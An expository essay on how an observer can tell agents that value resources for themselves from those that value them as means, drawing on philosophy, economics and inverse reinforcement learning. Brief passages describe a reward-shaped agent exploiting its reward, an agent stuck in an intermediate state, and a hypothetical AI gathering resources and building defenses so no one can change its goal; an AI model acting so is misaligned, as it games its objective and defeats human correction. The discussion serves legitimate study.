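# Telling agents that value resources for themselves from agents that value them as means

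## What it means to value resources for themselves or for something else

Some agents gather resources because they want to have them, and others because they plan to use them later for something else. An agent here is anything that chooses actions according to what it values, such as a person, firm or government. Philosophers treat the difference as a case of the older distinction between ends and means. Economists encounter it when they ask why rich households keep saving, and evolutionary theorists when they ask which motives survive competition. A miser and a philanthropist saving for a distant project can look much the same while they are gathering resources, and people who have to deal with either would like to know which one they are facing.

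### What a want depends on

Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) defines an instrumental value as something an agent wants only for its expected consequences, and a terminal value as something it wants for its own sake. Someone who wants to give their sick sister penicillin because it should cure her pneumonia would fight just as hard to keep it from her if they came to believe it would kill her. Their wish for her to live does not depend on any belief about penicillin.

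Yudkowsky admits that this wording has a flaw. Nobody would save the sister if her survival somehow led to the destruction of the Earth, so even the terminal value looks conditional on consequences. A simple model of a decision-maker fixes this. A utility function gives a number to each complete outcome, and a separate function gives the probability of each outcome for each action. If the sister's survival has utility 1 and her death 0, and she survives with probability 0.9 on penicillin and 0.3 without it, the expected utilities of the two actions are 0.9 and 0.3, so the agent gives her the drug. The outcome in which she lives and the Earth is destroyed gets its own, very low utility. Terminal values are part of the utility function and instrumental values depend on the probabilities, so a change in factual belief can reverse an instrumental value without changing any terminal value.

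A resource is anything an agent can hold in some quantity and put to many uses, such as money, land or fuel. An agent's stock is the quantity it holds at a given time. A terminal accumulator values holding resources for its own sake, while an instrumental accumulator values them only for how they will later serve a separate goal.

Even an agent that values resources for themselves uses some things only as means. A miser, for example, buys locks and bonds but wants neither for itself. The two kinds of agent differ in how an extra unit of stock relates to their end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) separates means that cause an end from means that are part of it. Flicking a switch causes a room to light up, whereas playing one measure of a sonata is part of playing the sonata. Similarly, an extra unit helps cause the end of an agent that values resources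 as means, but is part of the end of an agent that values them for themselves.

### Two endowments

Suppose two endowments each start with 100 units of money and earn 5% a year. The directors of one, the well foundation, want to dig as many wells as they can by year 50. A well always costs one unit, and they do not care whether they dig it in year 3 or year 50. The managers of the other, the growth fund, want the fund to grow and have no other plans for the money.

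If the directors dig at once, they get 100 wells from their 100 units. If they wait until year 50, growth of 5% a year gives them 100 × 1.05⁵⁰ ≈ 1,147 units, and they get 1,147 wells. So they wait, and while they do, the two sets of accounts can be identical.

| Year | Stock of either endowment | Wells that one unit yields if kept until year 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 163 | 7.0 |
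| 25 | 339 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 704 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 1,147 | 1.0 |

The right-hand column gives what economists call a shadow price, which is the goal progress that a unit of resources would yield if the agent kept it and used it at the best later time. This is all that a unit is worth to the directors, and it should not be added to the value of the wells. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry in an online reference work, warns that summing instrumental values can count the same good twice. If the directors counted 1,147 wells' worth of value for their money in year 0 and another 1,147 for the wells it will pay for, they would get 2,294, twice the number of wells that the money will pay for.

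Spending means using up resources to make progress on a goal, so investing them to gain more resources is not spending. When the directors put 20 units into a vineyard that they expect to be worth 21 a year later, they exchange one form of stock for another and have no more wells than before. If they dig ten wells in year 10, they use up ten units and give up the 70 wells that those units would have paid for in year 50. The growth fund's managers can buy the vineyard for the same immediate reason as the directors, that it is profitable. If buying it counted as spending, every accumulator would be spending from its first day, and there would be no period of pure gathering to study. The period before spending begins is called the accumulation phase. An instrumental accumulator's spending date is when it starts to spend, which is year 50 for the well foundation.

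The distinction is less clear when an investment suits only one goal. A foundation that buys drilling rigs in year 20 has not dug anything, but an observer could reasonably guess its goal. In the example, both endowments hold ordinary assets that would serve almost any purpose, so an observer doesn't have that clue.

### Limits, patience and ownership

Whether a want has a limit is separate from whether it is terminal, although people often assume that someone who never has enough money must want it for itself. The directors want as many wells as possible, with no upper limit, and they want resources only as means. If they wanted exactly 200 wells, 17.4 units in year 0 would be enough, and they would have no use for the other 82.6. The growth fund's managers could want a fund of exactly 500 units and still want those units for their own sake.

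Agents with either motive can be patient or impatient. The directors wait because waiting lets them dig more wells. If they counted each well as worth 6% less for every year of delay, waiting a year would turn one well into 1.05 wells worth 0.94 each, or 0.987 in total, so they would dig all 100 immediately. They would still value resources as means, but they would have no accumulation phase. Impatient managers who value resources for themselves might choose a single gain of 20% followed by no growth, although steady growth of 5% overtakes it in the fourth year.

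Wanting resources to exist is harder to distinguish from wanting to hold them oneself. Suppose a more skilful investor offers to take over either endowment and earn 6% a year, which would make 1,842 units by year 50. Someone who only wanted more wealth in the world would hand the money over. The growth fund's managers refuse because they want to hold the wealth themselves. The directors accept if they trust the investor to dig the wells, and refuse otherwise. An agent that refuses to part with resources may therefore value them either as an end or as a means. Here, "terminal accumulator" always means an agent that values holding resources as an end in itself.

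Agents can also differ in whose benefit they have in mind. Barrett, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, argues that desires can differ in their "targets" as well as their objects: a parent can want a child to win an award for the child's sake or for the parent's own. A manager might likewise want the fund to stay large for the heirs' sake. If the manager cares about what the money will do for the heirs, the motive is instrumental, even if the manager talks fondly about the fund.

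### Mixed motives and habits

Few real accumulators will value resources purely for themselves or purely as means, as the two endowments do. Suppose the directors of the well foundation have grown fond of having a big fund, so that a unit still in the fund in year 50 is worth half a well to them. They will still spend everything in year 50, as directors without that fondness would. If a kept unit were worth one and a half wells to them, they would dig nothing. If each additional well and each additional unit kept mattered a little less than the one before, they would divide the stock. For example, directors who maximize ln(wells) + ¼ ln(units kept) would dig 917 wells and keep 229 units. In all these cases the directors want the largest possible stock in year 50, so they accumulate in the same way until then. It therefore seems best to treat the two kinds of accumulator as the ends of a scale,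 which measures how much weight an agent puts on holding resources.

An agent may accumulate resources out of habit, without pursuing any goal. A clerk may reinvest the dividends each quarter because the office has always reinvested them. John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), observes that people go on doing from habit many things that they first did from a motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who wants health above all but still, out of habit, intends to smoke, and so lights up. The smoker reasons about means to an end, but the end is not something they most want. An agent that accumulates in this way values resources neither for themselves nor as means to something it wants, so habit is a rival explanation for experiments that seem to show an agent valuing resources for themselves. In principle, an obstacle reveals the difference, because an agent with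 a motive looks for another route, while an agent acting from habit may simply stop or carry on to no purpose.

### When a means becomes an end

Mill made the best-known claim that money can turn from a means into an end. He writes that there is nothing originally more desirable about money than about "any heap of glittering ...", and that it is worth only what it will buy. Yet people come to want money for itself because they have long associated it with the things it buys. The wish to possess it is often stronger than the wish to use it, and keeps growing even as the desires that money was supposed to serve fade. Power and fame can also become ends, but Mill thinks that they bring some immediate pleasure of their own, while money brings none. Money is therefore the clearer example, because the desire for money itself must have come from something other than such pleasure.

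Mill holds that people desire only happiness, and he reconciles this with the love of money by saying that, for people who love money, it is a part of happiness. G. E. Moore, in the *Hedonism* chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), finds a "naked and glaring contradiction" here, since a person who desires money in itself desires something other than pleasure. Moore may well be right about hedonism, but on both accounts the miser's desire for money no longer depends on buying anything with it.

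A miser who takes pleasure in having money, and not in any later use of it, counts as a terminal accumulator, though someone could still argue that the money is a means to that pleasure. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, traces this kind of reasoning to a confusion between two distinctions: whether a thing is good as an end or as a means, and whether its goodness is unconditional or depends on something else. Confusing them makes anything whose goodness depends on its being pleasant look like a mere means to pleasure. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value* (1999), likewise define final value as the value a thing has for its own sake, and separate it from value that rests on the thing's internal properties alone. Both papers are about what is good, not what misers want, but the same distinctions apply to wanting. If a miser loses interest in banknotes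 once the government withdraws them from circulation, that does not show that the miser planned to spend them.

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) generalized Mill's observation, arguing that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then become independent of them, so that any remaining bond is "historical, not functional". A miser may have learned thrift in real need, and it persists and even strengthens after the need has passed. A businessman whose fortune has long been safe works himself into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, to carry on with his plans.

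The everyday examples are suggestive but inconclusive, because the accumulation may still be a means to something else. The miser may fear that the bad years will return, and the businessman may want other people's esteem. The animal studies that Allport cites have better controls. Rats that learned a task when hungry often performed it when full, and rats that had learned a long path to a goal kept using it for a time after learning a shorter one. But habit explains these results about as well as a new motive does.

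The psychologist William McDougall made the related objection that if practice turns means into ends, people should be driven most by skills they have perfected, such as walking and dressing, yet these drive almost no one. Allport replies that only unfinished activities drive people. Children learning to walk do it for its own sake, but once they have mastered it they walk to get somewhere. Learning and craftsmanship hold people for life because nobody ever completes them. If Allport is right, accumulation is a good candidate for autonomy, because a fund can always grow larger.

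An agent counts as one kind or the other by what it values now, so the history of the two endowments is little help in classifying them. The well foundation could begin with directors who care about wells and by year 30 have directors, perhaps the same people, who care about the fund. Its charter would still mention wells, and its accounts need not show the year of the change.

### Whether the distinction is confused

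All of this assumes that an agent wants some things for themselves and everything else as a means to them. Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) offers a different picture. It contrasts a utility function, which is global but shallow because it scores every possible world by fairly simple features, with the goals of an architect planning a cathedral, which are local but deep. The architect has a detailed sense of how the parts should fit together and keeps working toward it, but might have no sensible way to score a different cathedral. The idea is inchoate, as Ngo says, but if minds work this way, an agent has no definitive list of terminal goals for us to find.

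Ngo is among those who conclude that the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals is confused. On this view, people start with a few vague wants and develop strategies for satisfying them. These strategies become fixed, and people develop further strategies around them. Similarly, the genes for chlorophyll came early and are hard to replace because so much else depends on them. This makes other plant genes seem to exist in order to pass them on, though evolution has no such purpose. Perhaps an agent's goals also differ only in how easily each gives way to the others. If so, it is also wrong to picture an agent that first accumulates resources and then spends them on what it wanted all along, because the agent develops its wants while it accumulates.

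One reply is that a network of goals can still have end points. If we draw an arrow from each goal to the goals it serves, any goal with no outgoing arrow is terminal. This test fails if the arrows form a loop. For example, the well foundation might want money in order to dig wells, and want wells partly because they attract donors.

A better reply is to examine one connection at a time instead of looking for a goal at the top. Suppose an agent wants resources that might also serve some other goal. If it came to believe that the resources would never advance that goal, and everything else stayed the same, would it still want them? This question makes sense even if the agent's goals form a tangled or circular network, because it amounts to removing one link and checking what the agent still wants. The agent may want the resources somewhat less, as one would expect if its motives were mixed.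 Ngo's alternative vocabulary, in which some goals have power over others and some are easier to replace, describes much the same dependence as a matter of degree.

The objection keeps some force. Yudkowsky, who defends the distinction, grants that people don't clearly feel the difference between their own ends and means, and that asking them "would you do X if Y" often helps but can mislead. If agents also acquire new ends as they accumulate resources, a verdict on the well foundation in year 5 may be out of date by year 40. That doesn't make the verdict meaningless, but it is a reason to record when it was made.

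Can an observer tell from an agent's behavior before it spends any resources whether it values them for themselves or as means to something else? Can competition between agents favor one motive over the other?

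## Why both kinds of agent can act alike before spending begins

When growth is certain and the end date is fixed, the two endowments' behavior before year 50 doesn't reveal what the people running them want. Both endowments reinvest everything and reach the same 1,147 units, although the well foundation's directors are saving to pay for wells and the growth fund's managers just want a larger fund.

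Any agent that prefers more units to fewer reinvests everything, no matter how much it values the extra units. Directors who badly want the first 200 wells and care only a little about the rest still prefer 1,147 units to 1,146. Managers reinvest everything whether they care about the fund's size in year 50 or in every year, because full reinvestment gives them the largest possible stock in every year.

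### Choices under risk

Once outcomes are uncertain, two agents that both prefer more to less can choose differently. Suppose that each year an endowment can either earn 5% safely or put the whole fund into a venture that is equally likely to gain 50% or lose 30%. The venture gains 10% on average. Directors who count every well equally choose the venture every year and expect 100 × 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 11,739 wells after 50 years, although 25 good years and 25 bad ones would leave them only 339. Directors who value each doubling equally, and so maximize expected ln(wells), choose the safe return because it adds ln 1.05 ≈ 0.049 to that total each year, while the venture would add ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.7 ≈ 0.024.

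Whether an agent accepts the venture depends on the shape of the function by which it values its final stock. Managers who value the final fund by its logarithm refuse the venture, while managers who count every unit equally accept it. An agent with either motive can have a function of either shape, so an endowment's caution doesn't show that it values money for itself.

### Working back from the spending date

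The general argument rests on Bellman's principle of optimality: whatever an agent has done so far, the rest of its best plan must be the best plan from where it now stands. As Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain, economists and machine-learning researchers both build on this principle when they infer preferences from choices. For the well foundation, the reasoning runs backward from year 50:

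1. Let V₅₀(s) be the value that the directors place on holding s units in year 50, which is what they can achieve by spending those units as well as possible. If they count every well equally, V₅₀(s) is simply s wells.
2. In year 49, the directors' choices affect the wells only through the stock they will hold a year later. They therefore choose the investment with the highest expected V₅₀. What they expect from that choice, for each stock they might have, is V₄₉(s).
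3. In year 48 they choose the investment with the highest expected V₄₉, and so on back to year 0.

The wells affect this calculation only through V₅₀. Managers who have no use for the money, but who also value holding s units in year 50 by V₅₀, would make the same choices as the directors, including the risky ones, because the rest of the calculation is the same. They would also make the same choices if their function were a × V₅₀ + b, with a positive, because multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant don't change the ranking of gambles in year 49, and therefore don't change it in any earlier year.

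This works even if the directors' function has an odd shape. Suppose that after 500 wells only rocky ground remains, where each well takes two units. The directors then value each unit above 500 half as much as each unit below it, and become more cautious when a loss could take them below 500. Managers who happened to care half as much about units above 500 would make the same decisions.

However, few managers would have a preference that changed at exactly 500 units. The argument proves that a terminal accumulator could behave as the foundation does, but not that such an agent is likely. An observer can still learn something from a pattern of conduct if they think it is more probable under one motive than under the other. Such a pattern is called a behavioral signature.

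The argument also requires both agents to have the same information and options. If only the managers have heard that a mine is about to fail, they will sell its shares first. The foundation's fund may grow more slowly if its charter forbids borrowing, but neither difference is evidence of motive.

Finally, there must be no news about the goal. If a geologist reports that the region has no groundwater, V₅₀ changes for the directors but not for the managers. Even the prospect of news can matter. Suppose a well in year 50 will cost either half a unit or two units, with equal probability, and two bonds are on sale at one unit each. The first pays two units if wells turn out cheap and nothing if they turn out expensive, and the second does the reverse. Managers who count every unit equally are indifferent between the bonds. Directors who count every well equally expect two wells from the first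 bond and only half a well from the second, so they buy the first, which could reveal their motive decades before they dig.

Under these conditions, competition that rewards only faster gathering cannot favor either agent, because both gather equally fast. Agents that use different functions to value their final stock can also behave alike for a long time, and economists' turnpike theorems describe when this happens.

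### Paying for gains and paying for holdings

So far the managers have cared only about the final stock. Someone who loves money presumably also enjoys it along the way, and whether that enjoyment affects their choices depends on what they enjoy.

The relevant mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers train software agents by giving them numerical rewards. They often add rewards for progress to speed up learning, but these can backfire. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe how Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

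Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The trainer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in potential. Moving from s to s′ earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight that the agent gives to a reward one step later. Without discounting, γ = 1, and a cyclist who rides in a circle earns nothing extra because every gain in potential comes with an equal loss. This method is called potential-based reward shaping.

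An endowment's stock can serve as its potential. Suppose the well foundation's board pays the directors a bonus worth as much to them as one well for each unit the fund gains, and charges them the same amount for each unit it loses or they spend. If Kₜ is the stock in year t and there is no discounting, the bonuses over T years add up to

(K₁ − K₀) + (K₂ − K₁) + … + (K_T − K_{T−1}) = K_T − K₀.

Every stock between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the directors finish by spending everything, K_T is zero and the total is −100 whatever they did along the way, so the bonuses give them no reason to change their plan.

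Payments for the level of the stock do not cancel in this way. Suppose the directors can choose between steady growth of 5% a year and a plan that doubles the fund in the first year but earns only 3.5% a year after that. The second plan keeps the stock larger through year 45 but results in fewer wells. The table compares the bonus with a payment, worth a twentieth of a well, for each unit held at the end of each year.

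| Value to the directors, in wells | Steady 5% | Doubling, then 3.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Wells dug in year 50 | 1,147 | 1,079 |
| Total bonus for gains, after charges for spending | −100 | −100 |
| Wells plus bonus | 1,047 | 979 |
| Total payment for holdings | 1,099 | 1,310 |
| Wells plus payment for holdings | 2,246 | 2,389 |

The directors still prefer steady growth under the bonus, but under the payment for holdings they switch to the other plan and dig 68 fewer wells.

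Klassen proves the general result by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of Bellman's equation. This lowers the value of every action available in state s by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action in each state, and they showed that without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of added reward is sure to preserve the best policy. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this to cases where the trainer has certain kinds of knowledge about how the environment behaves. Other payments may still be harmless in a particular environment. If the only investment available grew at a steady 5%, even the payment for holdings would not affect how the directors invest before year 50.

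Rewarding an agent for being in a useful position can do much more damage than the table shows. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that moves among three states: a waiting state worth 0, an intermediate state worth −1 and a goal worth a large amount. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the waiting state, where it usually stays for a long time. If the goal is worth 100 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the waiting state each period, the best policy earns about 0.97 per period. Suppose a trainer makes the intermediate state worth 5 because it leads to the goal. The agent then stays there, since staying earns 5 per period and continuing to the goal earns only about 1. Measured by the original values, it earns −1 per period, the worst possible result.

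The right payments for gains, however, can make planning unnecessary. Klassen notes that learning becomes easy if the potential of each state equals its true long-run value. For the well foundation, this means valuing each unit at its shadow price, which falls as year 50 approaches. When 5% is the best return available, full reinvestment earns zero in shaping payments each year, and slower growth earns a negative amount. Even a clerk who looked only one year ahead would reinvest everything. Someone who enjoyed gains valued at these prices and never thought about wells would accumulate as well as the most far-sighted director.

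All this depends on the potential of the final state. With discounting, the shaping payments add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The starting term is the same for every plan, but the final term may differ. As *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) explains, an agent can influence which state it ends in, so this term can change its best policy. The standard solution, proposed by Grzes in 2017, is to set the potential of every final state to zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that when software learns the potential from experience, trainers have to impose this condition themselves.

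In the foundation's case, the condition holds if the directors must either spend everything or give back the bonus on whatever they keep. If they may instead keep some units and the bonus after year 50, the leftover term becomes a terminal value placed on the stock. When the bonus is worth more than one well per unit, they dig nothing, just like directors who have grown fond enough of the fund.

### What an observer can recover from choices

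An observer usually starts with the agent's choices and tries to work back to its rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, determined how far this can go. Their agent takes better actions more often but takes every action sometimes, so the frequencies reveal how strongly it prefers one to another. Even an observer who knows these frequencies exactly cannot determine the rewards. If π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, then for any function v there is exactly one reward function that fits the behavior:

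f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

Here λ measures how erratic the agent is, v(s) is the value the agent places on being in state s, and E[v(s′)] is the expected value of v in the next state. The observer can choose the function v freely. The formula's last two terms are a shaping reward with the sign reversed.

With ten levels of stock and three investments, the reward function contains 30 numbers. The agent's choice probabilities must add up to one at each level, so only 20 of them are independent. That leaves ten degrees of freedom in the reward function, one for each level of stock. The observer therefore can't tell how much of a large stock's appeal comes from having it now and how much from what it will bring later.

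More data of the same kind does not solve the problem. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes this point for records of any size, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of states and actions over a fixed period. In that setting, an observer also learns nothing about rewards for events that never occur. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that an agent that always chooses the best action reveals even less, because the observer cannot tell from its choices how much worse the alternatives were.

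An observer might instead ask the agent to compare short stretches of its history. Skalse and colleagues prove that enough noisy comparisons would determine the reward for every possible step, if the agent judges each stretch only by the rewards within it. But people also consider what is likely to come next. Someone may choose vegetables over ice cream because they prefer the taste or because they want to be healthy. Marklund and colleagues show that if people judge single steps with the future in mind, a standard learning method outputs the long-run value of each state as if it were the reward. Both the directors and the managers would rather end a year with 400 units than with 300, so an observer using this method would conclude that both value money for itself.

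The ambiguity may not matter to someone who only wants to predict what an endowment will do under the same conditions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that observed behavior is enough to compare the value of different policies, as long as the environment and the agent's discounting stay the same. If either changes, the comparison generally requires further assumptions.

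### Why several environments can help

A change of environment can also supply the missing information. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer who sees choices based on the same reward function under two discount rates, or in two sufficiently different environments, can recover that function up to an added constant. With ten levels of stock and three investments, comparing the two sets of choices gives 30 equations for 20 unknown values, ten in each environment. If the environments differ in the right way, the equations have only one solution, apart from the constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for this that is easy to check.

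The same approach works in related problems. According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an experimenter who can freely design a mouse's surroundings needs only a few environments to learn what motivates it. No experiment can determine the scale of the mouse's rewards, but scale doesn't matter for telling ends from means. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) finds that an observer must see agents in several different groups to separate what they want for themselves from their concern for others.

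Comparing an agent's behavior in two environments has practical limits. The agent's rewards must be the same in both, but a foundation's directors may come to value the fund for itself between one observation and the next. If the environments are too similar, small errors in estimating behavior can produce large errors in the inferred rewards. Some environments are also less informative than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of two small grid worlds with the same features but different layouts, one of which leaves more reward functions possible than the other.

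The changes must also affect the link between units and wells. Suppose an observer watches both endowments at interest rates of 3%, 5% and 7%, with many kinds of risky venture on offer. Those observations could reveal exactly how the directors value each possible stock in year 50. But if the managers value it by the same function, the observer will recover that function for them too. None of these changes affects the link, so the observer learns how much each agent values the final stock but not why.

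### What a test has to change

To tell the motives apart, a test must therefore change either what the agent can achieve for its goal or the resources it has, while keeping the other fixed. A rise in the cost of wells does the first if it leaves the fund unchanged. The foundation could instead lose half its fund just as the cost of wells halves, so that it can still dig as many wells as before. Only directors who had come to value the fund for itself would mind. A fall in interest rates does neither, because it slows the growth of both funds and so also reduces the number of wells they can pay for.

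*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a simple test of the first kind. In one grid world, an agent run by a language model reliably collected the key it needed to open a door blocking its way to a goal. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The key still systematically influenced the agent's behavior. We would expect this if the agent valued keys for themselves, but also if it had learned that keys in such puzzles are usually worth collecting, or collected them out of habit. A good test must meet the criterion, but the observer must also make sure that the agent understands what has changed.

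An observer who doesn't know the agent's goal can still block every use of the resources at once. Suppose a law lets an endowment keep and reinvest its fund forever but never pay anything out. Managers who value the fund for itself have no reason to stop accumulating, but directors who value it only as a means have no reason to continue unless they expect someone to repeal the law.

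## Satiation and whether any amount is enough

Most observers cannot change the law or the cost of wells, but they can watch whether an agent ever stops accumulating resources. Under the oldest proposed test, someone who seeks wealth as a means should stop once they can pay for what they want, while someone who seeks it for itself should never stop. The proposal is that only instrumental accumulators, not terminal ones, have a satiation point, which is the stock beyond which more resources add nothing the agent values.

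### From Aristotle to Keynes

Aristotle makes this argument in the first book of the *Politics*, where he asks whether getting wealth is part of running a household. As Thakkar explains in *Aristotle on Moneymaking* (2023), Aristotle separates natural acquisition, which supplies what the household needs, from unnatural acquisition, which pursues property for its own sake. Useful things serve a purpose, so having more than the purpose requires does the owner no good and may do harm. King Midas, who turned everything he touched into gold and then starved, had plenty of money but no wealth in Aristotle's sense. Aristotle does not object to making money for a further purpose, and he approves of how the philosopher Thales cornered the market in olive presses. He also sees that people confuse the two activities because both use money and differ only in what they use it for.

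Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, restates the contrast as two circuits. A peasant sells corn for £3 and buys clothes, going from a commodity to money to another commodity. A merchant buys cotton for £100 and resells it for £110, going from money to a commodity to more money. The peasant has spent the £3, whereas the merchant has only "advanced", or invested, the £100. The peasant's wants limit the first circuit, but Marx argues that nothing limits the second, because £110 is still a finite sum and the merchant has as much reason to increase it as he had to increase the £100.

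In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people in progressive countries would be four to eight times as rich and might be able to satisfy every need that doesn't depend on what their neighbors have. He thought they would then turn to other things and recognize that loving money as a possession, unlike loving it as a means, is a "somewhat disgusting morbidity."

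The three writers differ a good deal, but the signature needs the same premises in each case:

1. An agent that wants resources as means has a goal that some finite stock would fully pay for.
2. An agent that wants resources for themselves always prefers a larger stock.
3. Agents stop gathering when more resources would add nothing they value, and only then.

If all three were true, an observer could read an agent's motive from whether it stops.

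### Limits and motives

The claim that an agent can have enough of a resource it values as a means holds only for some goals. DesRoches (2014), in *On Aristotle's Natural Limit*, argues that Aristotle's limit on wealth comes from an objective account of the good life and applies to people whatever they choose to do with their wealth, so it limits how much they ought to have. Aristotle recognizes that they may want more. He says that people with unlimited desires also want unlimited means of satisfying them, so they never have enough wealth even though they want it as a means.

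Keynes gives two more exceptions. The desire to be superior to other people may be insatiable, since a rise in the general standard of living also raises what it takes to stand out. He also says that it will remain reasonable to pursue wealth for others after it has stopped being reasonable to pursue it for oneself. A philanthropist who wants as many people as possible to lead happy lives can always use more wealth.

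Marx's circuits also don't help an observer tell the well foundation's directors from the merchant, because both trade in exactly the same way until year 50. Marx defines a capitalist as someone whose sole motive is to have more wealth, and doesn't infer that motive from the trading.

The claim about ends is no safer. A collector may want exactly one million coins and regard the next one as clutter. Marx's point about £110 and £100 applies to someone who wants money to grow, but not to someone who wants a particular sum. All four combinations are possible:

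| | Bounded: some stock is enough | Unbounded: no stock is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Directors who want money for exactly 200 wells | A philanthropist who wants as many happy lives as possible |
| Terminal | A collector who wants exactly one million coins | Managers who always want a larger fund |

An agent stops acquiring resources when a limited amount is enough for its goal, and this can be true whether it values the resources for themselves or as means. An observer therefore can't identify the agent's motive just by seeing whether it stops.

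Stopping could still be evidence if bounded wants are more common among instrumental accumulators. If half of instrumental accumulators but only a tenth of terminal ones had bounded wants, seeing an agent stop would multiply the odds that it is instrumental by five. Seeing it continue would multiply the odds that it is terminal by only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. But nobody knows the real proportions, and they would change if competition removed the agents that stop early.

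Finding out what changes the stopping point is more informative. If the expected cost of a well doubles, directors who want exactly 200 wells need twice the stock, while the collector still wants one million coins, regardless of what they will buy. This comparison can distinguish the two motives, but it works only on agents that have a target, and the observer has to guess which prices matter to them.

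Gathering usually takes effort, so an agent may stop before it has had enough. Suppose some managers value their fund by its natural logarithm, and count the effort of gathering one more unit as a loss of 0.002 on the same scale. At a stock of s, an extra unit adds about 1/s, so they stop at 500 units, although they would take more if it required no effort. If the effort halves, they continue to 1,000, while managers who want exactly 500 units stay there. An observer who wants to know whether an agent has had enough should therefore check whether it gathers more when gathering becomes easier.

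### Goals whose cost is uncertain

Even an agent with a bounded goal can want more resources if it doesn't know what the goal will cost. Suppose the directors want a single deep well and believe that its cost is normally distributed, with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 10. Their chance of affording it is the area under the curve to the left of their stock.

| Stock | Chance that it is enough | Gain from one more unit, in percentage points |
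|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 123 | about 99% | 0.25 |
| 131 | about 99.9% | 0.028 |
| 137 | about 99.99% | 0.0035 |

The last column never reaches zero, so these directors strictly have no satiation point, but their demand fades quickly. If a unit would add 0.1 percentage points of success in some other use, they stop gathering at about 127 units. If it would add only a tenth as much, they stop at about 135. Managers who value their fund by its logarithm would want ten times as much after a similar fall in the value of the other use.

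This depends on the shape of the distribution. If the chance that the well costs more than s units is (100/s)², which allows for very expensive surprises, the directors need 1,000 units for a 99% chance of success and about 3,162 for 99.9%. An observer who assumed a bell curve might easily mistake their caution for valuing money for its own sake.

*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the same reasoning to an imagined AI system that wants only to paint a particular car red. The system could still use extra resources to become more certain that the car was red and to build defenses to stop anyone from ever repainting it.

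According to the supplement, an agent with both a satiable want and an insatiable one is insatiable overall. Divers whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough oxygen don't stockpile it. If those people also want to make the world better without limit, their wants as a whole have no limit. An agent with many wants is therefore unlikely to be fully satisfied, since one unbounded want is enough to prevent it.

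I think this is right about what such an agent would take if it had to give up nothing, but it shows less about what the agent would make sacrifices to get.

Suppose the directors want 200 wells and also want as many trees as possible, but value a tree at only a thousandth of a well. Once they can pay for the wells, they will not work to earn the money for another tree if they dislike the work more than they value the tree. If they keep working, the observer learns that one of their wants has no limit, but can't tell whether they want more trees or are slightly fond of having a large fund.

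### People who earn more than they can use

People may also fail to stop because they never ask themselves how much is enough. This is hard to establish in real life, where anyone who works long hours may be saving for retirement, emergencies or heirs. In *Overearning*, Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013) therefore designed a laboratory task that removed those reasons to save.

Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) describes an experiment in which participants sat at a computer listening to pleasant piano music and could press a button to interrupt it with a noise like someone sawing wood. High earners got a chocolate for every 20 presses, and low earners got one for every 120. Afterwards they could eat what they had earned, but they knew from the start that they could not take leftovers with them.

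High earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3. Low earners earned 2.5. According to HuffPost, the high earners had predicted that they could eat only 3.75, so overestimating their appetites doesn't explain the surplus. Someone who wanted four chocolates would have needed 80 presses at the high rate and 480 at the low one. The averages imply roughly 215 and 300 presses, which is much closer to a fixed amount of work. The researchers concluded that people work until they feel tired, not until they have enough, which they call mindless accumulation. Hazlitt's *Why People Work For Rewards They’ll Never Get to Enjoy* reports that they connect the habit with a past in which people earned little for their work. Working until tired would rarely have produced a surplus then, and it produced none for the low earners.

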